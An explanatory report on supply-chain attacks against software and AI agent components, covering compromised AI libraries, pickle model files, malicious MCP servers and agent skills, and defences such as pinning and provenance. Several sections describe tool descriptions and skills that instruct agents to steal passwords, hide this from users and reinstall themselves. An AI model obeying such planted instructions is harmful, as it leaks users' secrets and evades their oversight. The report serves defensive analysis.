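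Ordinary tests would therefore have found nothing. A developer would have needed some reason to run a test with the computer's clock set to 2029. That test would have exposed the database packages almost at once, because the chance that 20 queries in a row run normally is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

A single crash could plausibly look like a random bug or failing hardware, as Pandya argues, but the pattern of crashes would be harder to explain that way. With a one-in-five chance of a crash per query, a program gets through about five queries before it stops, so by Pandya's estimate an online shop that makes 100 queries a minute would last about three seconds. Its owners would almost certainly notice, but they would have more trouble finding the cause, because the package might have been in place for three years and the developer who chose it might have left.

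One package imitated the name of Sharp7, a genuine library for communicating with Siemens industrial controllers, and included a complete working copy of that library. From installation until 6 June 2028, it could shut programs down on about one operation in five. Between 30 and 90 minutes after a program started, about 80% of the values the program wrote to the controller also began to disappear without an error. In a factory, a safety system might never receive a command that the program had recorded as sent. A short acceptance test would have ended before the lost commands began, though the crashes should have made the testers suspicious.

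The harmful part of each package was about 20 lines among thousands of lines of working code. Pandya says such packages pass code review because reviewers see familiar, functioning code, but does not describe any reviewer who read and approved these lines. The lines were not subtle, since a database library has no good reason to check whether a day in 2028 has passed or to shut down the program that uses it. The case is therefore weak evidence that careful readers miss dormant code, but much better evidence that a package can stay in a public registry for many months without anyone reading it carefully. Socket's AI scanner flagged the industrial package, but one correct flag does not show how often the scanner is right.

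SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that the packages are no longer on NuGet. Their removal does not affect copies already installed, and as of December 2026 the earliest trigger date is eight months away.

The targets were databases and industrial controllers, not AI systems. The case matters for AI software because it also uses ordinary packages for most of its work, including database access. A package usually runs with the same permissions as the program that imports it, so the same 20 lines of code would stop an AI agent as easily as an online shop. A scanner that examines only the agent's model would miss them.

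### XZ Utils

The best-known case of hidden code in a trusted package dates from 2024 and involved XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. According to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), a contributor using the name Jia Tan began submitting small, genuine improvements in late 2021 and wrote more than 500 patches across several projects. Meanwhile, the lead maintainer of XZ Utils came under sustained pressure on the project's mailing list. By early 2023, Jia Tan had become a co-maintainer who could change the code directly.

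The XZ Utils release of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight commits (recorded changes to the code) with malicious content, among much normal work. Years of legitimate contributions had made the harmful releases look like routine updates. A run of clean versions later had the same effect for postmark-mcp, an email tool for AI agents.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor without an audit, 34 days after that release. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing that remote logins used too much computing power. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund had not worked out exactly what the hidden code checked for, but it ran before a user had logged in and seemed likely to let an attacker in. By then, the harmful releases had reached mostly test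 versions of Linux systems.

Reading the public source code would not have been enough to understand the attack. Part of the backdoor was only in the release archives, the bundles that Linux distributors download and build. Most of the rest was in the source repository, disguised as compressed test files. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) points out that neither people nor automated tools can easily review such files. An unusually thorough reader could have noticed one clue, that no test in the February release used those files. The code also stayed inactive under some of the conditions investigators would normally set up.

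*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) records a discussion of the XZ backdoor among people who work on government software security. They said that buyers of commercial software have to trust the vendor, while users of open-source software trust the source code and the process that delivers it. The XZ attacker had gained control of that process, so a user who had read all the human-readable source code could still have installed the backdoor.

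### Compromised releases of AI libraries

Attackers can skip the years of honest work by publishing under a name that people already trust. They have done this with several widely used AI libraries since late 2024.

The most recent case involves agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents. On 17 November 2026 someone uploaded two malicious releases to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The uploads were 33 minutes apart, according to Read and two colleagues at the security company Wiz (*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, 2026). Both releases were gone less than an hour after the first appeared. They contained code that stole passwords and access keys, mainly for Microsoft's cloud services. The code ran whenever Python started on an affected installation, even if no program used agent-framework.

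The damage was probably limited. People download the package about 41,000 times a week, or around 220 times in a typical 55-minute period. Wiz found that the attacker's collection point had recorded at most 50 deliveries, although one delivery could contain several working keys.

The malicious code was not in the main branch of the project's public source code, which suggests that the attacker built the releases separately and uploaded them directly to PyPI. Wiz had not confirmed how the attacker did this. On 25 November Microsoft said it had closed the source repository as a precaution and could not yet give a date for reopening it. Microsoft said the attack did not affect the framework's other packages, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). The company advised affected users to rebuild their systems and replace any keys that the malicious code might have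 reached.

In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious releases more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. That is about 780 downloads a minute, while the usual rate for all versions of LiteLLM is about 1,700. PyPI therefore estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest, instead of one the user had pinned.

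The LiteLLM malware might have gone undetected for longer without a programming error. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, and the crashes led to its discovery. The first report reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* cites the incident as an example of the risk that a published package differs from its source code.

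Over four days in December 2024, an attacker published four malicious releases of Ultralytics, a library for recognizing objects in images. The releases used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency and were available for more than 12 hours (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*). Users noticed that the published package differed from the public code and that processors were running at full capacity (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*).

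Provenance records let PyPI's investigators reconstruct much of the Ultralytics attack. The records showed that the project's own automated build had produced the earlier malicious releases, so the harmful code must have entered either the source or the build. The later releases had no such record because the attacker had uploaded them with an old access token the project had never canceled. A user who required a provenance record would have rejected the later releases but accepted the earlier ones.

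### Immediate and delayed harm

The AI library attacks all did harm immediately or very soon after installation. They are case B, in which a harmful version replaces the harmless one that somebody approved. The NuGet time bombs are case A, because the harmful code was there from the day the user installed the package. XZ Utils was case B for someone who had audited an earlier version, and case A for someone who audited the February release.

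| Case | When the harm starts | Time until discovery or removal | Was the harmful code in the public source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuGet database packages | August 2027 or November 2028 | At least 10 months | Not known |
| XZ Utils | Probably when an attacker connects | 34 days | Partly |
| Ultralytics | At once | More than 12 hours | No |
| LiteLLM | On installation | About 2.5 hours | No |
| agent-framework | The next time Python starts | Less than an hour | No |

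Code that acts immediately tends to cause symptoms, which the many users of a popular package may report. Users of the NuGet database packages had nothing to report. This affects which defenses work. Pinning an earlier version, or waiting a few days before installing a new one, would have kept out all three AI library attacks. Neither would help much against a time bomb set for 2028, because the waiting period would end long before the harm began and pinning would keep the harmful version in place.

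Comparing the published package with its public source takes little effort, and a computer can do most of it. This check would have revealed differences worth investigating in XZ Utils and all three AI libraries. Developers often add generated files to a release for good reasons, so a difference does not prove an attack. If an author includes the harmful code in the public source or publishes no source, the comparison cannot help, and somebody has to read or analyze the package itself.

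One release can combine immediate and conditional harm. In May 2026, Microsoft's security researchers disclosed a malicious release of mistralai, the Python package for using the models of the French company Mistral. *mistralai PyPI 2.4.6 Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) relays their finding that the release mainly stole passwords and keys, but also had a part that deleted files only on computers in certain locations. Investigators who tested it elsewhere would have seen only the theft. The release downloaded its main program from a remote computer when someone used the package, so anyone reading the package's code would have found the download instruction but not the program. That instruction should have been enough to reject the release, since a library for using a language model has little reason to download and run an unknown program.

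These cases are also a biased sample, because they include only discovered attacks. Time bombs are probably underrepresented, since one that has not activated becomes public only if someone finds the code.

### Code inside model files

A model file can contain program code as well as numbers. Many developers have saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Loading the file runs these instructions, so an attacker can hide a malicious program in a file that also contains a working model.

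The harm comes from ordinary code that runs while the file loads, before the model answers anything, so testing the model's answers would not reveal it. Matsuoka's review includes confirmed cases of such code but none of learned backdoors.

Scanners can look for harmful code in a pickle file by listing the file's instructions without running them and flagging calls to dangerous functions. This works much better than searching weights for a backdoor because the instructions have a definite meaning. But a scanner that relies on a list of forbidden functions can miss dangerous functions that aren't on the list.

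Safer file formats make it unnecessary to search model files for harmful code. The best known is safetensors, developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face. A safetensors file lists the name, shape and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no place for executable code, so loading a file does not run any. For files in older formats, recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, accept only a limited set of harmless object types by default.

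Formats such as safetensors protect only the loading of the weights. Some models come with separate Python scripts, which can do anything the user's account allows if the user agrees to run them. The program that reads the file may also have security flaws. And a safetensors file can hold a backdoored model as easily as a clean one, because the backdoor is in the weights.

### How well AI models find planted code

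Reading every package is too much work for most organizations, so it matters whether AI models can help. One public test is BinaryAudit, which the software company Quesma built with Michał Kowalczyk, a specialist in working out what compiled programs do. A compiled program consists of processor instructions, without the names and structure that make source code readable. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to several open-source programs, including a web server and a remote-login program, then compiled them and gave them to AI agents along with free analysis tools. In most tasks the agent had to say whether there was a backdoor and, if so, identify the function that contained it.

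In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 37%. The team had not hidden the backdoors especially well, and thought a skilled human analyst could find them fairly easily. A few tasks only required the agents to say which of three programs had backdoors, without locating them, but these were not easier, as the team had expected them to be.

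Some failures were errors of judgment. Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in the web server in only five minutes, but Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed one in a program that manages network addresses. It found the function with the backdoor and saw that it ran system commands, but decided that this was part of the program's normal work. It never checked where the commands came from, so it missed that anyone on the network could send them in a message. Similarly, the automated agent in Treutlein and colleagues' audit noticed important evidence but left it out of its conclusions.

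The models also raised false alarms on clean programs 28% of the time, and some of these described code that did not exist. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001% for practical use. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim that a model meets this target would take tests on about 300,000 clean programs without a single false alarm.

Quesma's benchmark leaderboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, still shows a best score of 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has matched that score, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest setting solved 46% of the tasks without any false alarms, which may be more useful to an auditor. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs. Even a model with no false alarms on 33 clean programs could have a true false-alarm rate of about 9%.

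The leaderboard is a poor guide to what AI auditors can do in December 2026, because it lists none of the leading models released since the spring. It also doesn't measure how well a model would audit a typical Python package. Such an audit should be easier when the source code is available, but harder when an attacker has worked to disguise the harmful part, as in XZ Utils.

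## Plugins and skills that change after approval

Plugins and skills for AI agents, like software libraries, can turn harmful when users receive a new file (case B). Many also depend on a server or web page that somebody else can rewrite, so they can change without the user installing anything (case C). Security companies have reported real examples of both since September 2025.

### An email tool that copied every message

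Postmark is a service that businesses use to send emails from their software. Its official MCP server, which lets AI agents send emails through the service, is on GitHub. In September 2025 somebody copied its code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The copy worked as advertised for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

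A reviewer who approved one of the earlier versions would have found nothing harmful in the code. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compared version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18, the last release, and found no notable difference besides the malicious change. Checking the package's provenance would have worked better. Postmark says it had never published its server on npm, so anyone who asked the company would have learned that the package was not official. The package's files misleadingly listed a Postmark employee as the author. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, that employee had created the genuine server.

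Accounts differ on how long the package was harmless. Koi, the security company that reported the change, says the tool had become part of developers' daily work and warns that such tools can be legitimate for months before they become malicious. The release dates show a much shorter history. Snyk's timeline dates the first version to 15 September 2025 and the last to 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, the security company's record of the package as of 29 September, lists version 1.0.9 as 14 days old.

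The package was therefore clean for about two days, during which its publisher released a new version every three hours or so. A reviewer who counted the versions without checking their dates would have mistaken the new package for a well-established one. ReversingLabs also notes that the package declared no source code repository and that other public packages rarely included it. These are weak warning signs because many legitimate new packages share them.

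The number of users is less certain. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total, which fits Koi's figure of 1,500 a week for a package that existed for about ten days. Infosecurity Magazine's figure of 15,000 users is probably a slip, because it also says that about 20% of them were active and equates these with 300 organizations, and 300 is 20% of 1,500. The 300 organizations are a guess by Koi, which treated every download as a separate organization. Koi then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. None of these accounts identifies a confirmed victim.

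Koi's automated system flagged the new behavior, and the company published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the harmful release. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed the next day. The developer deleted the package from npm without answering Koi's questions. This stopped new downloads, but installed copies kept forwarding emails until users removed them.

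The tool reported only that it had sent the email, so an agent using it had no sign that anything was wrong. A person could have noticed the extra recipient in the email logs, where Snyk and Postmark told users to look. One test email sent with version 1.0.16 would probably have revealed it to a tester who checked the log and not just the inbox.

### A command tool with two backdoors

Five days after its first report, Koi described a second case, mcp-runcommand-server, a package that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. The first version, released on 6 September 2025, was clean. An update on 30 September added two hidden connections that gave an outsider control of the computer. One opened during installation and the other whenever the server ran.

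The package had hundreds of installs by then, but most were probably of the clean version, because Koi found the change while scanning marketplaces and published its report at about the same time as the update. Koi did not name any victims.

A reviewer of the first version would have seen a working tool that could run any command, because that was its advertised purpose. This made the later change harder to spot from the tool's abilities alone than it would have been in a package for formatting text, where code that runs commands would be suspicious. Examining the new version was also dangerous, because installing it on an ordinary work computer, even for a test, was enough to let the attacker in.

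### Cloned skills that began to steal passwords

The case with the largest install count involved skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, somebody copied all of Paperclip's public source code to a lookalike GitHub account on 2 July 2026. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web company Vercel. Their text was identical to the genuine skills, so a reviewer could have objected only to the account name.

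On 6 July the attacker added harmful code to the Paperclip program in the same repository but did not change the skills. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to the skills in seven places. The guide contained instructions for the agent to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. That program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, access keys and similar secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

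The main file of each skill still described ordinary tasks, so someone who compared only the main files with the approved versions could have missed the attack. An agent opened the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills contained no harmful instructions themselves but referred the agent to another skill that led to the guide. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against the genuine package.

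Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, found the skills late on 1 August when it ran a large batch in an isolated environment and saw some collecting credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out Zenity's commercial interest, but the quick removals suggest both platforms accepted the findings.

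Zenity Labs added up the registry's install counts for the whole family of related skills and got more than 1.7 million. One user can account for many installs, so the number of people affected is unknown.

Most of those installs probably came after the skills had changed. The registry's list of trending skills for 11 July showed about 46,600 installs in 24 hours across six of them. If the previous six days were no busier, fewer than 300,000 of the 1.7 million installs came before the change. The harmful guide was already available to everyone who installed the skills later. The clean period mattered mainly because it let the skills build up high install counts and reach the trending list, which later users could mistake for evidence of safety.

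The same attacker published two packages on PyPI that contained similar password-stealing code. Outside researchers reported the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned harmful. This suggests that people were watching the older registry much more closely, but it is only one attacker's case. The Python packages also contained the stealing program itself, which scanners are built to recognize, whereas the skills contained instructions for fetching it.

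A skill can also be hard to remove. In its announcement of the wider research, Zenity (2026) describes one skill that told the agent to change its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Another skill replaced one that came with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with itself and didn't tell the user. An approved component can therefore change even if its maker never updates it.

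### How much waiting would have helped

| Component | Clean period | Time from harmful change to discovery | Recorded use | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | About 2 days | Up to 8 days | 1,643 downloads | None named |
| mcp-runcommand-server | 24 days | About a day or less | Hundreds of installs | None named |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | 6 days | 3 weeks | 1.7 million installs, with repeats | Unknown |

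A few days' delay would have blocked the attacks on AI libraries, but in these cases even a week's delay would have blocked only the harmful command tool. One likely reason is that the email tool and the skills kept working normally, so users had no symptoms to report.

An organization that refused any component less than a month old would have avoided all three, because somebody discovered the harmful change in each before it reached that age. But a patient attacker could easily satisfy this rule, as XZ Utils shows, and the three cases may make it look more effective than it is. Researchers are more likely to have found the attackers who moved quickly than those who are still waiting.

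### Tool definitions that change on the server

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a case C attack in April 2025. As Fogel recounts, the company's test server first offered a harmless tool and later changed the tool's description. The new description manipulated an agent into sending a user's WhatsApp chat history to the attacker through a separate WhatsApp tool. The user had good reason to trust the WhatsApp tool, and reviewing it again would have shown nothing wrong.

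The Deadbugz campaign, which Fogel reported for Pillar Security in August 2026, applied a similar idea to real projects. A reviewer would have seen a server called productivity-suite with two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarizing it. Only after a client's third call did instructions appear in the tool definitions telling the agent to look for passwords and keys and to hide the search from the user.

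A tester could have exposed this, but only by continuing long enough and then requesting the definitions again. Someone who made ten calls and checked only the formatted text would have seen ten correct answers. Reading the server's source code would also have exposed it, because the operator had published the code, including the counting rule, and Fogel confirmed that the running server behaved as the code specified. Users of a remote server usually can't be sure of this, since the operator can run a different program from the published one.

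So the harmful instructions were on the operator's computer from the beginning. This is case C for the user, but closer to case A for an auditor who has the server's code.

The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. One account sent 23 of them to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine, and two were submissions to directories. When Fogel reviewed them, maintainers had merged none, 19 were closed, and four were still open. Pillar reported no victims.

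Deadbugz is therefore good evidence that attackers are trying this method, but not that it has succeeded. It also offers some support for checking components before adopting them, because the maintainers did not need to discover the three-call rule to turn down an unexplained request to connect their project to a stranger's server.

Whether a changed description leads to harm depends on the model and the application that runs the agent. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, tested the applications Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They wrote their own MCP servers with harmful instructions in the tool descriptions and ran each test five times. The applications fetched the latest descriptions when they restarted or when a user switched a server back on, and none checked the new text before passing it to the model.

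In one test, the descriptions tried to make the agent misuse the application's built-in tools, for example to read private files. This worked in all five runs for each of the seven combinations of model and application that used Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-4o, it worked in one, two or four of the five runs, depending on the application. Gemini's output sometimes flagged the instructions as abnormal, but the model followed them anyway. These models are well over a year old, so the success rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The applications' lack of checking is a separate weakness that a more cautious model can reduce but not remove.

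Cursor, Windsurf and Cline could display the full tool descriptions, so users who reread them after each restart might have noticed the new instructions. Few people are likely to do that by hand, which is why Fogel called for renewed approval.

Skills can change in the same way. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a June 2026 demonstration by the security firm AIR, which used a harmless payload. The skill passed scanning, and AIR then changed the skill's effect by replacing outside content it relied on.

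A skill in real use gave its publisher similar control. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it on ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw. The skill offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time someone used it, it first fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher a commission. By editing that list, the publisher could change what agents recommended to people who had installed the skill long before.

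A careful reviewer could have objected to this skill on the first day, because its instructions told the agent to fetch the list and always use the commission links. But no reviewer could have checked the advice it would give a month later. Unit 42 does not estimate how much money users lost, and the harm would be hard to measure, since a recommendation that pays a commission may still be reasonable.

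### How many servers are open to such changes

Li and Gao also surveyed 67,057 MCP servers, which they collected from six public registries in late June and early July 2025. Four of the registries mostly link to code on GitHub, while npm and Smithery host the servers' files themselves. They gathered the listings automatically, followed the links, and analyzed the code they could download. Some servers appear in several registries, so the number of distinct servers may be smaller.

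Li and Gao found 304 servers that an outsider could take over because the account hosting the code had been renamed and its old name was available. After a takeover, a registry's existing listing could send new users to the outsider's code. The vulnerable servers made up fewer than 1 in 200 of those collected, and Li and Gao did not show that anyone had carried out such a takeover.

Automatic updates expose many more users. A common command for starting MCP servers locally fetches the newest version from npm unless the user has pinned an older one. Someone who started postmark-mcp this way without pinning a version could have approved version 1.0.15 one day and run version 1.0.16 the next without choosing to update.

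The survey found little sign of actual attacks through tool descriptions. Li and Gao extracted 44,499 tools from servers written in Python and found 14 whose descriptions contained direct instructions for a model to do something harmful. Most of these seemed to be demonstrations. But the search covered only one programming language and only descriptions with a section marked as important, a common way of getting a model's attention. It also took place before the postmark-mcp case and more than a year before Deadbugz. Li and Gao collected each server only once, so they would have missed a server like Deadbugz that showed harmless definitions at first.

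### Skills that were malicious from the start

Many harmful skills were harmful from their first version. They belong to case A if they cause harm only when a condition is met. Otherwise, they are ordinary malware that a good initial review could catch. Counting them with skills that changed after approval would exaggerate how often approvals go out of date.

The most careful count comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, who collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They narrowed these down in stages:

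1. A scan of the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, partly with the help of a language model, left 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys. They used each skill three to five times with different inputs, under a 60-second limit. This left 762 that did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently examined the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

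One actor was responsible for 54% of the 157 confirmed skills, mostly imitations of known brands. The registries removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days of the researchers' report.

The true number is probably higher. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and found that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired during the test. They did not count these as malicious, and a trigger whose condition does not arise during a one-minute test may be harmless. Another 1.9%, or about eight skills, were attacks that could be detected only over more than one session. If the sample is typical, the test missed about 80 such attacks, half as many as it confirmed, though this estimate is rough because it rests on so few cases.

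Other researchers report much higher rates for ClawHub. Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. By 16 February 2026 it had found 824, or about 8% of a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. Part of the difference from 0.16% probably comes from where and when the researchers looked, since a large campaign was targeting ClawHub at the time. Liu and colleagues also counted only skills whose harmful behavior they had observed themselves. Neither rate applies to skills in general.

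ClawHub responded by adding automated screening, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42 found five harmful skills that remained available for download. One was the financial adviser with its changeable product list. Unit 42 describes the other four as already harmful when published, including two that delivered password-stealing programs for Apple computers. The first inspection missed these four, and checking for later changes would not have caught them.

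The two groups overlap, however, because a skill that is malicious from the start can also change. Of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 118 downloaded and ran code from elsewhere. Whoever controlled that code could replace it without editing the skill, so an analyst who had correctly worked out what such a skill did could not be sure it would keep doing the same thing.

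Nobody has measured how often plugins and skills turn harmful after approval. The surveys by Li and Gao and by Liu and colleagues each captured a single point in time, and Koi's totals for ClawHub do not separate skills that began clean from those that were harmful from the start. To measure the rate, researchers would have to follow the same components for months, saving each version and requesting tool definitions repeatedly, including after ordinary use. They would also have to judge which changes were harmful, since honest developers often update their tools too.

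## Verifying identity and checking every change

An organization can track its components by recording what it approved and comparing that record with what is running. The comparison shows whether a component has changed since the audit, but not whether it is harmless. If the auditor overlooked a time bomb, the unchanged component will pass every later check with the time bomb still in it.

| Step | Case A: harm present but dormant | Case B: a later version replaces the component | Case C: a remote source changes |
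|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | No | Shows newly added packages | Lists the sources to check |
| Pinning by hash | No | Yes, until the user accepts a new version | No |
| Signatures and provenance | No | Only if the attacker lacks the usual key or build process | No |
| Comparing tool definitions | No | If the new version changes the text | If the operator changes the text |
| Renewed approval | No | If the reviewer recognizes the harm | If the change is visible and the reviewer recognizes the harm |
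| Waiting before updating | If someone finds the harm in time | If someone finds the harm in time | No |
| Withdrawal | After discovery | After discovery | After discovery, by disconnecting |
| Scanning again later | If a newer scanner recognizes the harm | If a newer scanner recognizes the harm | No |

### An inventory that keeps up

A software bill of materials is a list of everything in a program. For an AI system, it needs to include every model, package, skill and MCP server, with its exact version or hash. It also has to include components the developers never chose themselves, such as the dependencies of the packages they installed. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) notes that a project using npm commonly has orders of magnitude more indirect dependencies than direct ones.

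On 31 March 2026, attackers used a compromised account to publish malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package. These versions brought in another package, an indirect dependency for axios users, which installed a remote-control program (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). Anyone comparing the full list of packages before and after the update would have seen an unfamiliar name.

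For a remote source, the inventory should include the address, the operator and a copy of what the source returned on the day of approval.

Agents make such a list hard to keep current because they add packages as they work. Using data from dozens of organizations, the company Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting indirect dependencies (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). More detailed figures from the same research, 0.3 to 1.2 packages a day per agent and three agents on the average computer, are consistent with this estimate (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

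If a developer's machine gains 350 packages a month at an even pace, an inventory taken on the first of each month will be missing about 175 of them on an average day. The software that installs packages therefore has to add each one to the inventory as it installs it.

### Pinning

Unless a developer pins a package, npm records a range of acceptable versions, such as 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, and installs the newest one that fits. For a pinned package, comparing hashes shows whether the file has changed. With the common 256-bit hashes, the chance that a different file matches by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

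Pinning only the packages that a project names directly can increase its exposure to malicious updates. A simulation by He and colleagues modeled how the dependencies of a large sample of npm packages and GitHub projects would have changed over 12 months. Pinning direct dependencies increased exposure in projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, which made up about 26% of the GitHub projects. The pinned packages can still accept new versions of their own dependencies. Pinned versions are also more likely to conflict with the versions other packages need, and npm resolves such conflicts by installing several versions of the same package.

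A lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, solves most of this for a finished application. But a package cannot pass its lock file on to the projects that use it, and unpinned versions can change whenever someone regenerates the file. In a second simulation, coordinated pinning by 100 carefully chosen packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update across npm by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm added a feature that let packages pass on their whole pinned lists.

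Users can pin models too. Hugging Face, for example, lets them request an exact revision of a model but supplies the newest one by default. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its hash, so an organization that does either needs to record the original hash, the settings and data it used, and the new hash.

### Signatures and provenance

A hash is only as trustworthy as its source, which is why publishers sign their releases. A model usually consists of several files, so a signing tool hashes each one, lists the hashes and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released such a tool in 2025. A valid signature shows that the files are complete and unchanged since the key holder signed them.

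A valid signature does not prove that an update is safe, as the case of SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, showed in 2020. Attackers had entered the company's build system and added a backdoor to updates of its Orion product. The company signed these updates as usual, so they passed signature checks, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The backdoor then waited up to two weeks before contacting the attackers. An independent rebuild from clean source code would have produced a different file, but customers of a commercial vendor can rarely do that. He et al. name the case among the incidents that brought malicious updates to wide attention.

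Since July 2025, npm has offered Trusted Publishing, which lets a maintainer specify which GitHub repository and automated workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token, and npm exchanges it for permission to publish that expires within minutes. Maintainers no longer need a long-lived password that someone could steal. Each release also carries a provenance record, which GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes as cryptographic proof of the package's source and build environment.

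The proof is equally valid if an attacker controls the build, as several attacks in 2026 demonstrated:

- On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development tools, through the project's own release process. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. The uploads took six minutes, according to AutoDoc Security Notes.
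- On 1 June, an intruder with a maintainer's account published more than 30 malicious Red Hat packages by running a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches (side copies) of the code. Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* points out that every trust check passed and that the protected main branch was never touched.
- In September, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another compromised package with valid provenance, as Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported.

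Users might have caught the Red Hat attack by requiring the provenance record to name the branch from which the project normally publishes, instead of accepting any valid record. This check would not have helped with TanStack, because the project's usual release process produced the malicious versions.

A flaw in the Trusted Publishing system also became public in October 2026. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, but npm identified an approved repository only by its name until a first version had been published from it. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (Lakshmanan, 2026) quotes Bloom Security's comparison with a lock that checks the address on the door but not who owns the house. If a maintainer had renamed, moved or deleted the repository, somebody else could sometimes claim the old name and gain the right to publish the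 package.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. It confirmed the flaw on its own package, and the resulting release had valid provenance. A user who checked only the repository's name would have seen the expected name. Zorz reports that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed the report on 9 June and announced a fix on 2 October. An approval now expires after 48 hours if it has not led to a release, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not make clear in its statement whether this also covers approvals used before the change.

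Missing provenance can be more informative than valid provenance. AutoDoc Security Notes argues that users could have caught the axios attack because the malicious versions lacked the provenance record that genuine ones carried. Adventures in Nodeland argues that such a record would not have exposed the attack, because the attacker had taken over the maintainer's session and the record would have named the maintainer. The two sources also seem to disagree about whether axios normally published through a verified build. In general, whether provenance helps depends on how far the attacker got, as the two kinds of malicious Ultralytics release showed.

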